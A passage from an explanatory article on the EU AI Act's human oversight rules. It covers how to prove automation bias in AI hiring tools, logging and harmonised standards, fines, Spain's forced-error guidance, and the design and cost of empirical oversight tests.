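Proving bias also requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the difficulty with a hiring example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker. A provider states that its tool is fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men for interview. The women's selection rate (0.30) is 75% of the men's (0.40), so the tool fails the provider's own test.

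The overseer notices this but lets the selection stand. She may have deferred to the tool, or she may have read the applications and concluded that these were the seven best candidates. She could reasonably defend the selection, because a fourth woman would have made the rates equal, and a difference of one person in groups of ten could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the same rates would be much harder to attribute to chance.

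Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider's threshold does not bind her. Article 14 requires her to protect fundamental rights, so she has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. The provider, the employer and a court could each assess the same seven invitations differently. The problem is worse for AI systems that assist judges, because the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure.

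An authority would therefore have a stronger case if it started with undisputed errors. If the tool misread the dates on 40 CVs and the recruiter accepted 35 of the resulting scores, the employer cannot reply that the recruiter had a different idea of fairness.

### What the records can show

Because experiments after the fact are costly, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the most practical form of proof. A psychologist would review the conditions the overseers worked in, using the technical documentation, the logs and the information the overseers received.

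Time stamps are the simplest of these records. If the recruiter accepted 200 scores four seconds apart, she cannot have read 200 CVs. Longer intervals are harder to interpret, because a file may have been open while she was on the phone. A record of which documents she opened would help, and so would any assessment she entered before seeing the score.

The software may not keep such records. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the first part of *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European standards body CEN, sets out how. The draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. One purpose of the logs is to help deployers monitor the system, which could include recording overrides. But the only heading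 in the draft about people who review outputs concerns remote biometric identification. A hiring tool might therefore log its scores thoroughly but keep a poor record of what the recruiter did with them.

The draft is more helpful on how long to keep logs. If a possible harm is irreversible, the logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. That could matter to a job applicant who learns only years later why she never got an interview.

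Records of the interface are better evidence against the provider. Old versions of the software can show whether the recruiter could open a CV from the score, how many steps an override took and when a warning appeared. Internal test results may reveal even more. If the provider knew that recruiters in its trials missed most wrong scores and responded only by adding a sentence to the manual, it would struggle to defend that choice under Article 9.

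Override patterns can help show who is responsible if the authority can compare customers. Suppose 50 employers use the same ranking tool. If recruiters at nearly all of them accept most of the wrong scores, the design is a likely cause. If recruiters at one employer accept far more wrong scores than the rest, the authority should look at that employer's workload and training. With only one employer's records, the authority cannot tell which explanation is right. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it remains unclear how to divide responsibility precisely between a breach of Article 14 and a breach of Article 26.

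Even with good records, an expert can usually testify only that the conditions made over-reliance likely, not that it caused a particular rejection. The two sides' experts may also disagree. One could cite the radiologists who followed wrong mammogram categories, and the other the recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who mostly ignored their AI. The Court of Justice depends heavily on the parties for such facts. Laux and Ruschemeier report that in past cases with uncertain science, the court has looked at the experts' credentials, their field and whether they worked for a public or private institution.

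### Fines and enforcement

A provider whose system does not meet Article 14 breaches Article 16(a) of the Act. Article 99(4) allows a fine for this breach of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to deployers that breach Article 26. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A software company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €30 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €10 million a fine of up to €300,000.

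National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The authority is normally the financial supervisor for credit scoring by banks, and usually the data protection authority for most uses by police, border guards and courts. Each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so a benefits office that ignored Article 26 might risk only an order to change its practice. For a company, an order can be more serious than a fine, because an authority can also have a non-compliant system withdrawn from the market.

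Under Article 85, anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The Act does not give rejected applicants compensation, so they would have to seek it under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Authorities cannot punish a breach of Article 14 or 26 until those articles apply, which for hiring tools is in December 2027.

### How harmonised standards change the burden of proof

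A company can reduce its legal risk by following a harmonised standard. The European Commission requests these standards, and the European standards bodies write them. JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, does most of this work for the AI Act. After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it and, if it accurately reflects the law, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

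From then on, the law presumes that a system that complies with the standard meets the requirements the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that does not use one must show in another way that its oversight measures are good enough. If the standard required little on automation bias, a company could meet it and the authority would face all the problems of proof described above. The presumption does not extend to the employer's duties under Article 26.

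The framework's third part, prEN 18229-3, covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page for the draft, describes it as intended mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

DIN's contents list for the draft includes a clause on "Automation bias and human factors", with separate parts headed "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Each part takes up no more than a page. The draft is on sale from about €105, and its headings don't show who would have to carry out a test, what they would measure or what result would be good enough.

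Other headings cover matters that Article 14(4) leaves out. In a part on risk management, one clause is called "Overload and conflict" and another concerns the "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Here too, the headings do not show whether a provider would have to limit an overseer's workload or merely consider it.

The standard may arrive only shortly before the law applies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC said in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that they wanted the AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. They asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft is positive, CEN and CENELEC will skip the usual final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

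The quality management standard gives a rough idea of when the human oversight standard might be ready. In October 2025 the two bodies said that the public enquiry on the quality management standard would start within weeks. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) reports that the finished standard was available about ten months later. At the same pace, the oversight standard would appear in mid-2027, close to the planned publication date of 30 May 2027 for the part on logging. The Commission would then have about half a year to review the oversight standard before the rules for hiring tools apply, and companies would have even less time to redesign their products.

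### The Spanish supervisor's forced errors

Companies that cannot wait for a standard can look at national guidance. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight written during a pilot scheme with companies. The guide is not binding, and the agency planned to update it after the 2026 amendment.

AESIA's main recommendation against automation bias is a "forced error" mode. The provider builds a function that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer uses it before introducing the system and when training staff. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another, a system for awarding social aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs.

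The agency wants this mode available only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could lead to a real one. That is a sensible precaution with insulin, but staff will know they are in a test and will probably perform better than they do every day. Planting errors during ordinary work, as airports do with baggage screeners, would avoid this problem.

AESIA also recommends training followed by an assessment, and asks that the system record both what it proposed and what the person finally did. That record would fill part of the gap in the draft logging standard. For high-risk systems, the agency generally prefers that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when there are many, but it does not say how many a person can validate properly in a day.

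The guide is less convincing on how to interpret test results. AESIA suggests that a doctor who corrects the insulin dose has shown adequate vigilance, but a single error, caught or missed, proves little. The guide sets neither the number of errors to test nor a pass mark. It also describes point (b) as a reminder that the system's users bear final responsibility, although the provider and the employer control most causes of over-reliance.

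### A standard tied to current research

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the "state of research" on automation bias. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with what psychologists learn about its causes and remedies. Similar clauses are common in technology law and save lawmakers from rewriting a rule whenever engineers find a better solution. Preferably, the clause would cover research on human-AI interaction as a whole, so that a company could not reduce automation bias by making overseers reject good advice.

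They would have liked such a clause in Article 14 itself, but in 2025 they thought an amendment unlikely and turned to the standards instead. Lawmakers amended the Act a year later but did not change Article 14.

One objection to the clause is that the science is unsettled, so a company could hardly know which measure the law required. Asking for a judgment before the advice reduced over-reliance in some experiments but not in others, and only one trial supports the traffic light for physicians. But research can rule out some measures even when it does not identify the best one. The flight simulator results, for example, already count against relying on a permanent "Verify" label. The clause would therefore work better as a minimum than as a description of best practice.

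Cost is a more serious objection. Laux and Ruschemeier call testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias the "gold standard", but acknowledge that lawmakers and standards bodies are unlikely to demand it for all high-risk systems. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

Another worry is that industry may influence who decides what the state of research is. Companies that sell AI systems can afford to send experts to standards committees and to pay for studies. A complainant to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, questioned the range of experts in JTC 21 and asked the Commission for documents on their affiliations. The Commission sent the Ombudsman a detailed response in February 2026. Laux and Ruschemeier concede that industry may capture standard-setting, but expect courts to give more weight to findings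 from public or independent institutions. That would help only in cases that reach a court, and a standard that creates a presumption of compliance makes such cases less likely.

### What a sound test would contain

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with empirical tests. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that overseers have heard of automation bias, but this doesn't show that the overseers catch errors. An empirical test shows what overseers do, but it costs more, requires people who know how to run such studies, and its results may not generalise well to other workplaces. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear answer. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass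 as compliant, because a company can always argue afterwards that it chose the best available option.

To test a ranking tool well, the software company might enlist 80 recruiters from its customers rather than its own staff, with the same mix of experience as real users. Each would judge whether 100 applicants meet the requirements of a post. Independent experts would have already agreed on the right answers. Half the recruiters would see the tool's assessments, and the other half would see only the applications.

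The tool is 90% accurate, so ten of the 100 assessments are wrong. The company should take these errors from the tool's own failures where it can, and include good applicants whom the tool ranked low without any warning. Some of the 90 correct assessments should look surprising, so that a recruiter cannot pass by rejecting whatever seems odd. The results might be:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
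|---|---|---|
| Right decisions where the tool is right | 80% | 95% |
| Right decisions where the tool is wrong | 70% | 62% |
| Right decisions overall | 79% | 91.7% |

The group without the tool provides the baseline for the second row. Recruiters with the tool got 38% of the cases with errors wrong, while recruiters without it got 30% of the same cases wrong, so the tool's bad advice accounts for about eight percentage points. Without this comparison, an inspector might blame automation bias for all 38%, or a company might blame the difficulty of the cases.

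The company has to choose the pass mark before it sees the results. Suppose it uses the thresholds from the earlier example, which require recruiters to correct at least 60% of the errors and override no more than 5% of the right assessments. It might also allow a loss of up to ten points compared with recruiters who had no advice. The tool appears to meet all three thresholds.

But 40 recruiters with ten errors each provide only 400 relevant judgments. The margin of error around 62% is about five points either way, or somewhat more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so the true figure could be 57%. To show convincingly that recruiters correct at least 60% of errors, the company would need a result of about 65% or higher, or many more participants. A test with ten recruiters and four errors each would have a margin of about 15 points and could hardly distinguish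 good oversight from bad.

Recruiters in the test should also work at a realistic speed. If they correct 62% of errors when given five minutes per application but only 20% when given 48 seconds, the company should tell its customers in the instructions for use how much time each application needs.

The company could measure awareness separately by asking each recruiter, after the test, how many of the tool's errors she thinks she accepted. A recruiter who accepted six but guesses one is not aware of her tendency to over-rely, even if she has been trained. An accurate guess would not prove that she will do better next time, but it would match the wording of point (b) more closely than a signed training form.

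At five minutes per application, the 80 recruiters would need about 670 hours. If they cost €40 an hour, that is roughly €27,000, before the company pays anyone to design the test and establish the right answers. A company with hundreds of customers can spread this cost, but a start-up may struggle to afford it, especially if it has to repeat the test after every major update. The employers could share some of the work by running smaller tests with the provider's forced-error mode. These tests would also show whether their own workload or training causes problems.

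More accurate tools are harder to test. At 99% accuracy, the company would have to plant more errors than occur in practice. A pass would then show that people can catch errors when they expect them, and the employer would still have to check whether they do so during normal work.
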